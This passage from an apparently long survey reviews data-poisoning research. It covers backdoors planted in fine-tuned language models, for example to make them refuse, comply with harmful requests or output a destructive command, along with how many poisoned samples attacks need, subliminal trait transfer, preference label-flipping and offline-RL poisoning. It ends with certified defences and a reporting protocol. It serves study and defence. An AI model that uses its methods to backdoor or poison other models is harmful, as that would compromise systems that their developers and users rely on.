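| Qwen-2-14B | 52.2% | 90.5% | 0.35% |
| Qwen-2-32B | 47.6% | 91.0% | 0.18% |

The mean across all 12 models was 38.8%. It was lower on two story-writing tasks, at 22.0% and 12.3%, perhaps because their prompts leave the model less freedom. Mean spillover on the poem task was below 0.5%, so someone testing the model on other tasks would probably miss the attack.

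Sun and colleagues found no significant relation between model size and attack success. Success mostly rises with size among the Qwen-2 models but falls slightly from the smaller Gemma to the larger one. Only two models have more than 10 billion parameters, and both are from the Qwen-2 family, so the test provides little evidence about models above that size.

An attacker who can release only one file can't choose the best version for each model. The version with the highest average success rate, which mentions any year five times per example, succeeded 77.9% of the time across the 12 models. But no version exceeded 57.1% on Mistral-7B, so under the universal criterion the attacker could guarantee at most that rate across all 12 models.

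### How the victim fine-tunes

Most of these victims used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They also learned to predict only the responses, not the prompts. Sun and colleagues changed each of these settings on three models. The two LoRA columns with response-only training come from separate comparisons, so their figures differ slightly.

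| Model | All weights trained | LoRA | LoRA, responses only | LoRA, prompts and responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.0% | 41.1% | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9% | 47.9% | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.1% | 40.3% | 37.1% | 4.4% |

Training all the weights almost eliminated the attack. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's influence in a few weights, while full fine-tuning spreads it out. However, the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, so each training step could change the trained weights more. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

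Gemma and Qwen were about equally vulnerable when trained only on the responses. Training on the prompts as well made little difference to Gemma but reduced the attack's success rate on Qwen from 37.1% to 4.4%. An attacker who had tested the poison only with response-only training would not have expected this difference.

Full fine-tuning doesn't always protect a model from poisoning. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of a shopping agent on 200 clean recordings and two poisoned ones. Most poisoned pairs failed, but the strongest pair they found made the agent pursue the attacker's product in 91% of tests.

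### Poison chosen on one model and tried on nine others

Muhamed and colleagues mainly study which poisoned examples an attacker should use. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the examples, even with the same model, clean data and number of poisoned examples. This raises the question of whether a set that works well on one model also works well on others.

Researchers fine-tuned nine other models on each of twenty poisoned sets, ten chosen for their effect on LLaMA-3-8B and ten chosen at random. Each set plants a backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests, answer with a destructive computer command, or agree to harmful requests.

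The transfer test measures loss instead of attack success. The loss is low when a model given the trigger assigns a high probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in the attacker's response. A loss of 0.26 corresponds to a typical probability of 77% per token, and a loss of 1.5 to about 22%.

The best chosen set beat the best random set on six of the nine models for refusal, six for compliance and four for the command. Many of the margins were small, and for refusal eight of the nine were 0.04 or less. On Qwen3-4B, the chosen set had a loss of 1.497 and the random set 1.525, but with losses that high, probably neither backdoor worked reliably. On Mistral-7B, the best random set for the command reached a loss of 0.006, far better than the best chosen set's 0.438.

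These comparisons pick the best of ten sets separately for each model, which an attacker who doesn't know the victim can't do. Averaging each set's loss over all nine models comes closer to the universal problem. By that measure, the best chosen set beat the best random set for all three behaviours, but the margin for the command was small. The scores were 0.927 and 0.936, where 1 is the average for random sets. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that the command backdoor often needs examples selected for the particular model.

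Other poisoned sets were chosen using a model's gradients. Under the first-order account of transfer, a victim's own gradients should be the best guide to what will harm it. Yet across ten models and three behaviours, the set chosen with the victim's own gradients was never the most effective. If the source of the gradients made no difference, the victim's own set would have come first by chance in about three of the 30 cases. For these models, gradients at one point in training seem to be a poor guide to the outcome of the whole run.

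### How many poisoned documents a larger model needs

If larger models train on more clean data, the same poison makes up a smaller share of their training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether this protects larger models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens per parameter. The poison was meant to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

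The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. It didn't work with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and again got similar results. They suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text in their training data.

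Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with poisoned examples to plant a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, but the number of poisoned examples mattered much more for the attack's success. They saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

This seems to conflict with a result from Muhamed and colleagues, who found that the attack's success rate fell to zero when they doubled the clean data. Their victim computed each training step from the whole dataset, so doubling the clean data roughly halved the poison's weight in every step. When the victim instead trained on small batches of the same data, a few poisoned examples could dominate individual steps, and the success rate reached 71% in some runs. Souly and colleagues similarly suspect that a model needs a certain number of steps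 on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. A constant number of poisoned examples may therefore be enough only if the victim trains in small batches, as developers usually do.

The results also don't show that the backdoor would survive in a finished product. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive realistic safety training.

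### When the data carry a trait that nobody can see

In all these attacks, the poisoned text contains the behaviour the attacker wants, so any model that learns to reproduce the text can pick it up. Subliminal learning, by contrast, can pass on a trait that the training data never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes began to express a fondness for cats too.

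Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model acquires the teacher's traits mainly when the two share a base model. This is probably because the numbers carry statistical traces of the teacher's weights, which influence a student with similar weights but have little effect on other models. A human reviewer would struggle to recognise such data as harmful, but an attacker would need to know the victim's base model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the student can also acquire traits related to the teacher's, so even with the right base model, the attacker may not get exactly the intended result.

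*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect most reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its method.

### Flipped preferences

A preference dataset contains prompts, each with a pair of responses and a label showing which response people preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model to predict the labels, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, while keeping it close to a reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model.

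Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who can only flip labels in an existing dataset and wants a DPO learner to adopt a target policy. They assume a simple "log-linear" policy, in which fixed features of the prompt and response determine the probabilities. Let $\Delta\psi$ be the difference between the features of the two responses, and let $o$ be 1 if people preferred the first response and $-1$ if they preferred the second. The loss for one comparison is

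$$-\log \sigma\big(o\,\beta\,\Delta\psi \cdot (\theta - \theta_\mu)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta$ and $\theta_\mu$ are the parameters of the policy and the reference model, and $\beta$ is a setting chosen by the developer.

Flipping the label changes the gradient by $o\,\beta\,\Delta\psi$ at every point in the policy's training. Suppose the learner gives the recorded preference a probability of 70%. The record pulls the learner towards that preference with a strength of 0.3. After the flip, it pulls the other way with a strength of 0.7, a total change of 1. At a probability of 95%, the strengths are 0.05 and 0.95, and the total change is again 1.

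The attacker can therefore compute the clean gradient at the target policy, $g^\dagger$, and look for flips whose shifts add up to $-g^\dagger$, without simulating training. No shift is longer than $2\beta$, so the attack needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert / (2\beta)$ flips. For example, a gradient of length 5 with $\beta = 0.1$ requires at least 25 flips. The target may be unreachable however many flips the attacker makes, and deciding whether it is reachable is computationally hard in general.

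Defenders can use the same property. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) calculates, before training begins, how much influence flipping each label could have, without knowing which labels the attacker changed.

The shifts depend on the victim's features, so flips that cancel the gradient for one base model may not cancel it for another. In neural networks whose features change during training, a flip's effect generally changes too. The theory therefore describes a victim-specific attack and doesn't guarantee that it transfers.

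### Would the same flips affect RLHF and DPO equally?

In the simplest case the two learners are nearly the same. Suppose a linear reward model with weights $\omega$ uses the same features as the policy, and the developer then finds the best policy exactly. Its parameters are

$$\theta = \theta_\mu + \frac{\omega}{\beta}.$$

Substituting this into DPO's loss gives the reward model's loss, except for the penalty that each learner places on large weights. If both penalties have strength $\lambda$ in their original forms, DPO's has strength $\lambda/\beta^2$ when written in terms of $\omega$. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's penalty is 100 times as strong, which holds DPO closer to the reference model. If the developer matched the penalties, the same flipped labels would produce the same policy with both learners.

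In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) estimate how many comparisons an attacker has to add to teach a target policy to a model trained with RLHF or DPO. They find that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. They fit the poison to each learner separately, so their theorem compares two victim-specific attacks.

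Nika and colleagues' bound for DPO is informative only when the target's parameters are far from the reference model's. If no feature vector is longer than 1 and $\lambda = 1$, that distance must be more than about 17 with 1,000 clean comparisons and more than about 167 with 100,000. They consider distant targets realistic, but the required distance grows with the square root of the dataset's size.

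Other researchers regard DPO as the more fragile method. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) states that it overfits noisy labels because it lacks the smoothing effect of a separate reward model. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) argues that DPO adds vulnerabilities of its own. These views needn't contradict the theory. The equivalence doesn't hold in practice because the reward model is a separate network with different features and the developer only approximates the best policy.

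*PoisonBench* (2024) tests one attack on DPO and four other preference-learning algorithms, but all five train the language model directly on preference data. To test the disputed comparison between RLHF and DPO, researchers would need to train the same base model with each method on the same flipped dataset.

### How these tests differ from the control tasks

Gong and colleagues' nine victims on D4RL used the same poisoned data in different ways. The fine-tuning tests on language models varied the base model but kept the learning rule almost the same. Every language model learned to reproduce the responses in its dataset, much as behavioural cloning reproduces actions.

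Poison transfers more easily between learners that copy their data, because they tend to copy the poison too. Behavioural cloning can resist poisoned rewards because it ignores rewards, but none of the 12 models in *PoisonForge* could ignore the part of the data that the attacker had changed. The language models also started with broadly similar abilities from pretraining, while D4RL learners usually start from random weights.

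In Sun and colleagues' experiments, changing how a model learned affected the attack's success more than changing the model. Mean success ranged from 25.9% to 52.2% across the 12 base models. On Llama-3.1-8B alone, it ranged from 2.9% to 47.9%, depending on whether the victim trained all the weights or used LoRA.

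## Can attacks with different assumptions be compared fairly?

If two groups had tested the poem attack on Llama-3.1-8B with the same poisoned file, one using LoRA and the other full fine-tuning, the second group would have reported a much weaker attack. Poisoning papers differ in many such choices, and any of them can explain a gap between two published results.

Before ranking two attacks, a reader has to check whether they match on:

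- what the attacker knows about the learner, its settings and its training data;
- which parts of a record the attacker can change, such as rewards, actions or states;
- how the researchers measure the budget;
- whether the attacker acts before, during or after training;
- what the attacker wants, such as general failure or failure only when a trigger appears;
- how much tuning and computing time each attack received;
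- which implementation of the victim the researchers trained, and how well it does on clean data.

When two attacks have unequal budgets, a comparison can still be evidence that the one with the smaller budget is stronger. Zhao and colleagues gave their own backdoor a 5% budget and BAFFLE a 10% budget. The smaller budget makes the result more convincing where their backdoor did more damage, but the comparison is inconclusive where BAFFLE did more, because its larger budget could be the reason.

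### Grading what the attacker knows

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018, *Technical Report*) argue that the labels "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse. They note that earlier work called two attackers "black-box" even though one knew exactly how the victim represented its inputs and the other had only the raw data. A real malware detector might combine a public architecture with private training data and a mix of known and secret features, which fits neither label.

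Their FAIL model grades an attacker on four dimensions:

- Features: which features of the data can the attacker read?
- Algorithm: does the attacker know the type of learner, its training method and its parameters?
- Instances: how much of the victim's training data does the attacker have?
- Leverage: which features can the attacker change?

For each dimension of a published attack, Suciu and colleagues then ask whether the researchers stated the attacker's limits and whether they tested the attack under those limits. If a paper doesn't state a limit that matters, the attack depends on a hidden assumption.

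The policy contrast attacker, for example, is weak on algorithm and leverage because it doesn't know the learner and can change only rewards, but it is as strong as possible on instances because it has the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues state that the attacker has full data access but didn't test one with less data. This omission matters because, as Suciu and colleagues explain, a partial sample can have gaps that the full dataset doesn't. An attacker who exploits those gaps will overestimate the damage.

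FAIL treats the budget as a separate constraint and has no dimension for timing or computing time. A more recent risk framework, *FRAME* (2025), separates some of the cases FAIL was designed to distinguish. It lists black-box attacks that use the victim's training data separately from those that use surrogate data, and records whether the attacker receives feedback during training.

### What happened when image attacks took the same test

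Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, measured how much these choices matter for image classifiers. They first reproduced four attacks under conditions close to those in the original papers. All four try to make the victim put particular images in the wrong class:

- feature collision gives poisoned images nearly the same internal representation as the target image;
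- convex polytope surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisoned images;
- the clean-label backdoor distorts training images and adds a visible patch;
- the hidden-trigger backdoor gives ordinary-looking images the representation of a patched image.

The attacks were originally tested under very different conditions. Feature collision used 50 poisoned images against a variant of AlexNet, an old architecture, and convex polytope used five against a ResNet-18. The clean-label backdoor used 500 against a victim model trained from scratch, while the hidden-trigger backdoor used 800 against one with only its last layer retrained.

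Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested every attack on the same task. No pixel could change by more than 8/255 of the brightness range. They poisoned 1% of the images in the CIFAR-10 tests, chose targets at random, and ran 100 trials per test. In the transfer tests, the victim started with a network pretrained on a different dataset. The attacker knew this network in the white-box test but not in the black-box test. The table gives success rates in percent and includes two newer attacks with results only from the standard tests.

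| Attack | Near-original conditions | Standard, white-box transfer | Standard, black-box transfer | Standard, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26 |

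The hidden-trigger backdoor went from last of the original four to first in the black-box test. But the differences in that column are only a few points, and each figure has a standard error of two to three points. The new order is therefore less reliable than the finding that every attack in that column succeeded less than 10% of the time. The changes are clearer in the white-box and from-scratch columns, where bullseye polytope had by far the highest success rate in the white-box test but almost never worked in the from-scratch test.

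Single changes to the original conditions also had large effects. When the victim used a more common optimiser and randomly flipped and cropped its training images, the success rate of feature collision fell to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%. Flipping the target image reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the share of poisoned images at 1% while varying the size of the training set. The success rates didn't follow a consistent trend, and the curves for feature collision and convex polytope crossed. So which of the two attacks looks stronger depends on the size of the training set, even at the same percentage budget.

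*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still cites this benchmark as evidence that results vary with the training method, architecture and dataset. *SoK* (2025) offers what it calls the first unified benchmark for poisoning in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. But *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and calls for standard datasets, metrics and reporting formats.

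*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues against the benchmark's practice of averaging over random targets, because it mixes easy targets with hard ones, and recommends reporting success on the hardest. It also estimates each target's difficulty without running an attack, including a lower bound on the number of poisons required. None of this work provides a standard test for offline reinforcement learning.

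### Converting one budget into another

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 rewards, each of size 1. One attacker inverts 300 of them and another shifts 600 of them by 1.

| Attack | Largest change, $B$ | Total change, $C$ | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert 300 rewards | 2 | 600 | 30% |
| Shift 600 rewards by 1 | 1 | 600 | 60% |

The second attack is no larger than the first on two measures but twice as large on the third. A paper that limits $B$ and $C$ would allow the second attack wherever it allowed the first, but a paper that limits the share to 30% would forbid the second.

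Which attack does more harm depends on the learner. Suppose 500 of the records show a good action with a reward of 1, and 500 show a bad action with a reward of −1. The first attacker flips the sign of 150 rewards for each action. The second sets 300 rewards for each action to 0. Both attacks change the average reward to 0.4 for the good action and −0.4 for the bad one, so they have the same effect on a learner that compares averages. They have different effects on a learner that compares medians. After the first attack the medians are still 1 and −1, because most of the rewards are intact. After the second, both medians are 0, so the learner has no basis for choosing the good action.

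The three measures do obey one rule. The total change can't exceed the largest change multiplied by the number of changed records, so

$$\text{records changed} \ge \frac{C}{B}.$$

This gives at least 300 records for the first attack and 600 for the second. In Xu and colleagues' main tests, $C$ is 0.6 times the sum of all absolute rewards and $B$ is twice the largest absolute reward. If the average absolute reward is half the largest, an attacker who uses all of $C$ has to change at least 15% of the records, and possibly far more.

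No such rule connects changes in rewards with changes in states or actions. A 5% change in the angle of a robot's knee has no equivalent in units of reward.

### CSDPC: removing rare behaviour from the data

The difficulty is clearest in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which presents an attack called CSDPC. The idea is that a learner needs examples of rare but important behaviour. Driving data, for instance, consist mostly of driving straight ahead, but a policy that never learns to turn will crash. The attacker makes small changes to states and actions so that rare behaviour looks like common behaviour:

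1. Group similar state-action pairs into clusters. The attacker can cluster the raw numbers or the internal features of an agent trained on clean data.
2. Describe every five-step sequence by its cluster labels, merging repeats. The sequence 3, 3, 3, 7, 7 becomes the pattern 3, 7.
3. Count the patterns and select the rarest.
4. Try several small changes to each rare sequence, and keep the version whose pattern is the most common in the dataset.

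In most tests, no change exceeds 5% of the largest entry in the state or action.

The theoretical argument uses a coverage coefficient, $\kappa$, which is the largest ratio between how often the policy to be learned visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. The developers argue that this ratio can reach $\kappa^l$ over a sequence of $l$ steps, and that an upper limit on the learner's error grows with it. If $\kappa = 2$, the ratio can reach $2^5 = 32$ over five steps.

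A higher upper limit doesn't mean that the error itself rises. The coefficient also counts only sequences that appear in the data, so it can fall if the attacker removes a rare sequence completely. The theory therefore gives a reason to look at rare sequences but doesn't explain the damage, so the case for CSDPC rests on its experiments.

The table shows how much of its return each victim lost when the attacker poisoned 1% of the data. In each cell, the first figure comes from clustering raw data and the second from clustering an agent's features.

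| Victim | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 86%, 92% | 88%, 93% | 87%, 89% | 68%, 84% |
| BEAR | 91%, 93% | 90%, 94% | 88%, 90% | 71%, 87% |
| BCQ | 84%, 90% | 89%, 93% | 81%, 84% | 67%, 85% |
| Behavioural cloning | 86%, 92% | 89%, 93% | 87%, 90% | 67%, 82% |

CQL and behavioural cloning learn in very different ways but lost almost the same share of performance on every task. The raw version of the attack uses no information about the victim, so these results look like those of a strong universal attack.

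But each result comes from a single random seed, and some are surprisingly strong. In one test on Walker2d, the attacker could see only 1% of the data, and CQL still lost 70% of its return at a poisoning rate of 1%. The rate is presumably a share of the data the attacker can see, because the same tests include a 5% rate for attackers who see only 1%. The dataset has a million steps, so this attacker changed about 100 of them, or about 500 if the rate counts five-step sequences. Small changes to so few steps seem unlikely to ruin a policy. Other researchers should replicate this result before anyone relies on it.

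The developers also claim that an attacker with 1% of the data achieves 86% of the full attack's effect. That figure matches a test with changes five times as large as usual. With the usual limit on the size of changes, the figure is 81%.

### One table with three kinds of attack

The CSDPC paper compares its attack with BAFFLE and with three attacks on agents trained online. It acknowledges that the online attacks can't run on a fixed dataset, and includes them to evaluate CSDPC more fully. It concludes that CSDPC is the most effective when the changes are of equal or nearly equal size. The table below lists the comparisons.

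| | CSDPC | BAFFLE | Online attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Recorded states and actions | Records, plus the agent's observations in use | The observations of a trained agent |
| Goal | Poor performance at all times | Poor performance only after a trigger | Poor performance during the attack |
| Victim | CQL, according to the label | CQL | PPO |
| Reported loss on Walker2d | 96% | 55% | 70% to 82% |

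The online attacks leave the training data unchanged, so they aren't poisoning. In the Walker2d row, the nominal size of the changes is 0.05 for both CSDPC and the online attacks, but this doesn't make their budgets equal. For CSDPC, the number limits how far the attacker can move each poisoned state or action in the training data, and a separate limit sets the share of the data poisoned. For the online attacks, it limits changes to the agent's observations while it acts.

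BAFFLE is a backdoor attack, so its test requires the agent to behave normally when the trigger is absent. CSDPC would fail that test because it damages normal behaviour. BAFFLE's figures also cover only 20 triggered steps and use the worst agent's return as the zero point, whereas CSDPC's use a return of zero. On CSDPC's scale, BAFFLE's 59% loss on HalfCheetah becomes 64%.

The label on CSDPC's own row also seems wrong. The row's three figures match the averages over all four victims, with a 5% poisoning rate and clustering by features. CQL's own loss on Walker2d in that test was 94%. This barely affects the ranking, but the row doesn't show the 1% attack that the paper emphasises.

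The paper's internal comparisons are fairer because they keep the victim, the data and the size of the changes the same. It reports that CSDPC did more damage than changing random sequences, changing sequences with high estimated values, or deleting the rare ones. But the evidence that it matters whether the changed steps are consecutive is weak. At a 1% rate, changing consecutive steps reduced CQL's return by 85%, while changing scattered steps reduced it by 83%.

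Comparing CSDPC with the policy contrast attack would be just as misleading. On medium-level Walker2d data, CSDPC cut CQL's return by 86%, and the policy contrast attack cut its score by about 11%. But inverting every reward cut it by only about 17%, so attackers who can change only rewards may not have been able to do much more damage. Most of the gap could come from CSDPC's access to states and actions.

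### Baselines borrowed from online learning

Xu and colleagues compared the policy contrast attack with random reward inversion and two attacks adapted from online learning. They chose random inversion because they considered it the only non-trivial attack on offline reinforcement learning in the literature, and the other two as the most closely related of the remaining attacks. The comparison is fair in that all the attackers change only rewards, have the same nominal limits and don't know the victim's algorithm.

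The adapted attacks, however, lost their main advantage because they can no longer influence which data the learner collects. They also rely on random policies, which a pessimistic learner will often ignore. Beating them shows that choosing policies supported by the data helps, but not that the policy contrast attack is close to the best possible.

A stronger baseline would be as simple as the online attack but would choose a random policy from those that the data support. Xu and colleagues could train several policies on random subsets of the recordings and promote one of them. If this baseline did as much damage as the policy contrast attack, the search for good and bad policies would add little.

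The attacks also differ in how much computation they need. The policy contrast attacker trains six policies before releasing the data, while random inversion requires no training. A fair comparison would give the baselines the same number of attempts, for example by letting the attacker try six random policies and keep the one that does the most harm to a surrogate.

### The missing victim-specific comparison

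A universal attacker, who doesn't know the victim, does less damage than one who does. To estimate the difference, researchers have to run two kinds of attack on the same dataset with the same budget, one where every victim trains on a single shared poison and one where each victim trains on poison fitted to it. The difference in damage is the highest return under the shared poison minus the highest return under the fitted ones.

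Suppose three victims score 40, 55 and 60 on the shared poison, and 20, 50 and 30 on the fitted ones. The difference between the highest scores is $60 - 50 = 10$ points, even though the fitted poisons lower the average score by about 18.

No D4RL study appears to report both figures. Xu and colleagues studied only black-box attacks, which they list as a limitation. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced Global Budget Allocation but doesn't compare it with a universal attack. It also limits the squares of the changes, so its results can't fill the gap in Xu and colleagues' tests.

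Comparing CSDPC's two versions gives a rough idea of how much knowledge of the victim helps an attack. Across all tasks, the raw version cut the return by 83% on average and the feature version by 90%. If the features came from the victim's own algorithm, some of that seven-point difference reflects knowledge of the victim. The CSDPC paper mentions a mismatched encoder only in a test on AWAC, which suggests that the encoder matched the victim in the other tests. But learned features might improve the clustering whatever algorithm produced them, and neither version is the best attack of its kind.

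As an easy first step, Xu and colleagues could repeat their attack with a surrogate that runs the victim's algorithm. This would show whether matching the algorithm helps at all, although an attack designed around the victim's training could do much better.

### What surviving an attack proves

When learner $A$ performs well on one poisoned dataset, this proves only that one poison failed against one implementation. In the notation used for the universal problem, $v(A)$ is the lowest return that any poison within budget can force on $A$. Every tested poison $\Delta$ gives an upper limit on it:

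$$v(A) \le J(A, \Delta).$$

An algorithm's performance under one attack gives an upper limit on its robustness, and a stronger attack can only lower that limit. Xu and colleagues suggest that AWAC is more robust because it resisted their attack, but it did poorly against another attack, BAFFLE.

A certificate proves a lower limit on the victim's performance, or proves that its choice of action can't change, under every attack within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

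*COPA* obtains certificates by voting. The defender divides the recorded trajectories into separate groups and trains a policy on each, so adding or removing a trajectory affects only one policy. Suppose that in some state, 35 of 50 policies vote to brake and 15 vote to accelerate. Each corrupted policy can reduce the margin of 20 by at most 2, so the decision can't change if the attacker corrupts nine policies or fewer. The certificate therefore covers nine additions or removals, but only four replacements, because the new trajectory may fall into a different group from the old one and affect a second policy.

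Some states have small margins, such as the moment in a game of Pong when the ball reaches the paddle. Because good actions often stay the same from one step to the next, *COPA* also pools votes over several recent states, which can widen the margin.

To certify the total reward, *COPA* follows every sequence of actions that the attacker might cause, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. The method also requires an environment without randomness and discrete actions, so it can't be applied to D4RL's robot tasks, where the actions are continuous.

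Liu et al. avoid the search by using differential privacy. They add random noise to each training update, which limits how much any small set of records can influence the result. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, one of their guarantees is

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge e^{-\epsilon}\big(J(\pi) - bq\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy learned from clean data, $\tilde\pi$ is the one learned from poisoned data, and $q$ is a small probability. The number $\epsilon$ grows with the number of changed records and shrinks as the defender adds noise. If the clean return is 90, $b$ is 100, $q$ is 0.001 and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the poisoned return is at least $0.607 \times 89.9$, or about 54.5.

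The noise also makes the policy worse on clean data. The table shows results for two Atari games with deep Q-learning. The last column gives how many trajectories can change, on average, without altering the chosen action.

| Game and training method | Clean reward | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no protection | 20.1 | – |
| Freeway, *COPA* | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway, medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 |
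| Freeway, high noise | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout, no protection | 385.4 | – |
| Breakout, *COPA* | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout, medium noise | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout, high noise | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At similar clean rewards, Liu et al.'s method tolerates almost six times as many changes as *COPA* on Freeway but only slightly more on Breakout. The budgets may not match, though, because Liu et al. count a replaced trajectory as one change. If they didn't convert *COPA*'s figures, the table understates their method's advantage against an attacker who replaces trajectories.

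Liu et al. also report that their method keeps at least half the reward on Freeway with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for *COPA*. But the Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories, so 0.008% is less than a tenth of one trajectory. If 0.008 is a fraction instead of a percentage, the improvement is about ninefold, not nine-hundredfold.

Their method also works on continuous actions, and they tested it with IQL on HalfCheetah. The average reward on clean data fell from 96.5 without noise to between 83.4 and 90.5 with noise. For the same guarantee, the method tolerated about ten times as many changed transitions as changed trajectories. Each trajectory has about 1,000 transitions, so the trajectory certificate covers more changed records in total. But it offers less protection against an attacker who changes one step in each of many trajectories.

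Certificates also limit universal attacks. A universal attack uses one poison against many learners, while a certificate covers many poisons against one learner. Suppose the class of possible victims includes a learner with a certified return of at least $L$. Then

$$V^* \ge v(A) \ge L,$$

and no attacker with the same budget can promise to keep every learner in the class below $L$. The guarantee applies only to the certified training method, so it doesn't protect ordinary IQL. It may also fail to cover attacks that change many records slightly. If the policy contrast attack changes at least 15% of the records, a certificate for 7% doesn't apply to it.

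### A protocol for reporting attacks

The following protocol would make results on offline reinforcement learning comparable:

1. State the attacker's knowledge and access on each FAIL dimension, along with the attacker's goal and when the attack takes place.
2. For a universal attack, make one poisoned file per dataset, using a surrogate that isn't among the victims. Publish the file and train every victim on it.
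3. For each type of data changed, report the largest change, the sum of changes, the sum of their squares, and the shares of transitions and trajectories affected. Give the amounts that the attack used as well as the limits.
4. On the same data and within the same limits, test random changes, the strongest earlier attack with the same goal, and an attack fitted to each victim. Give each attack equal tuning and computing time.
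5. Name the victims' implementations and settings, and check their clean scores against published ones. Include a victim that nobody used while developing the attack. If the universal claim excludes some learners, such as those that ignore rewards, explain why.
6. Repeat the whole procedure at least five times, with new poison and new training seeds each time, and report the spread.
7. Report every victim's clean and poisoned return, the highest poisoned return, and the price of universality. For a backdoor, add the return without the trigger and how often the trigger appears.
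8. Before calling a learner robust, attack it with poison designed for it, and give a certificate if one is available for that training method and budget.

A small version could use two datasets, one of expert recordings and one of medium-replay data. With five victims, five repetitions and five conditions (clean data, random changes, an earlier attack, the universal attack and the fitted attack), it would need 250 victim training runs, plus the computation needed to make the poison.
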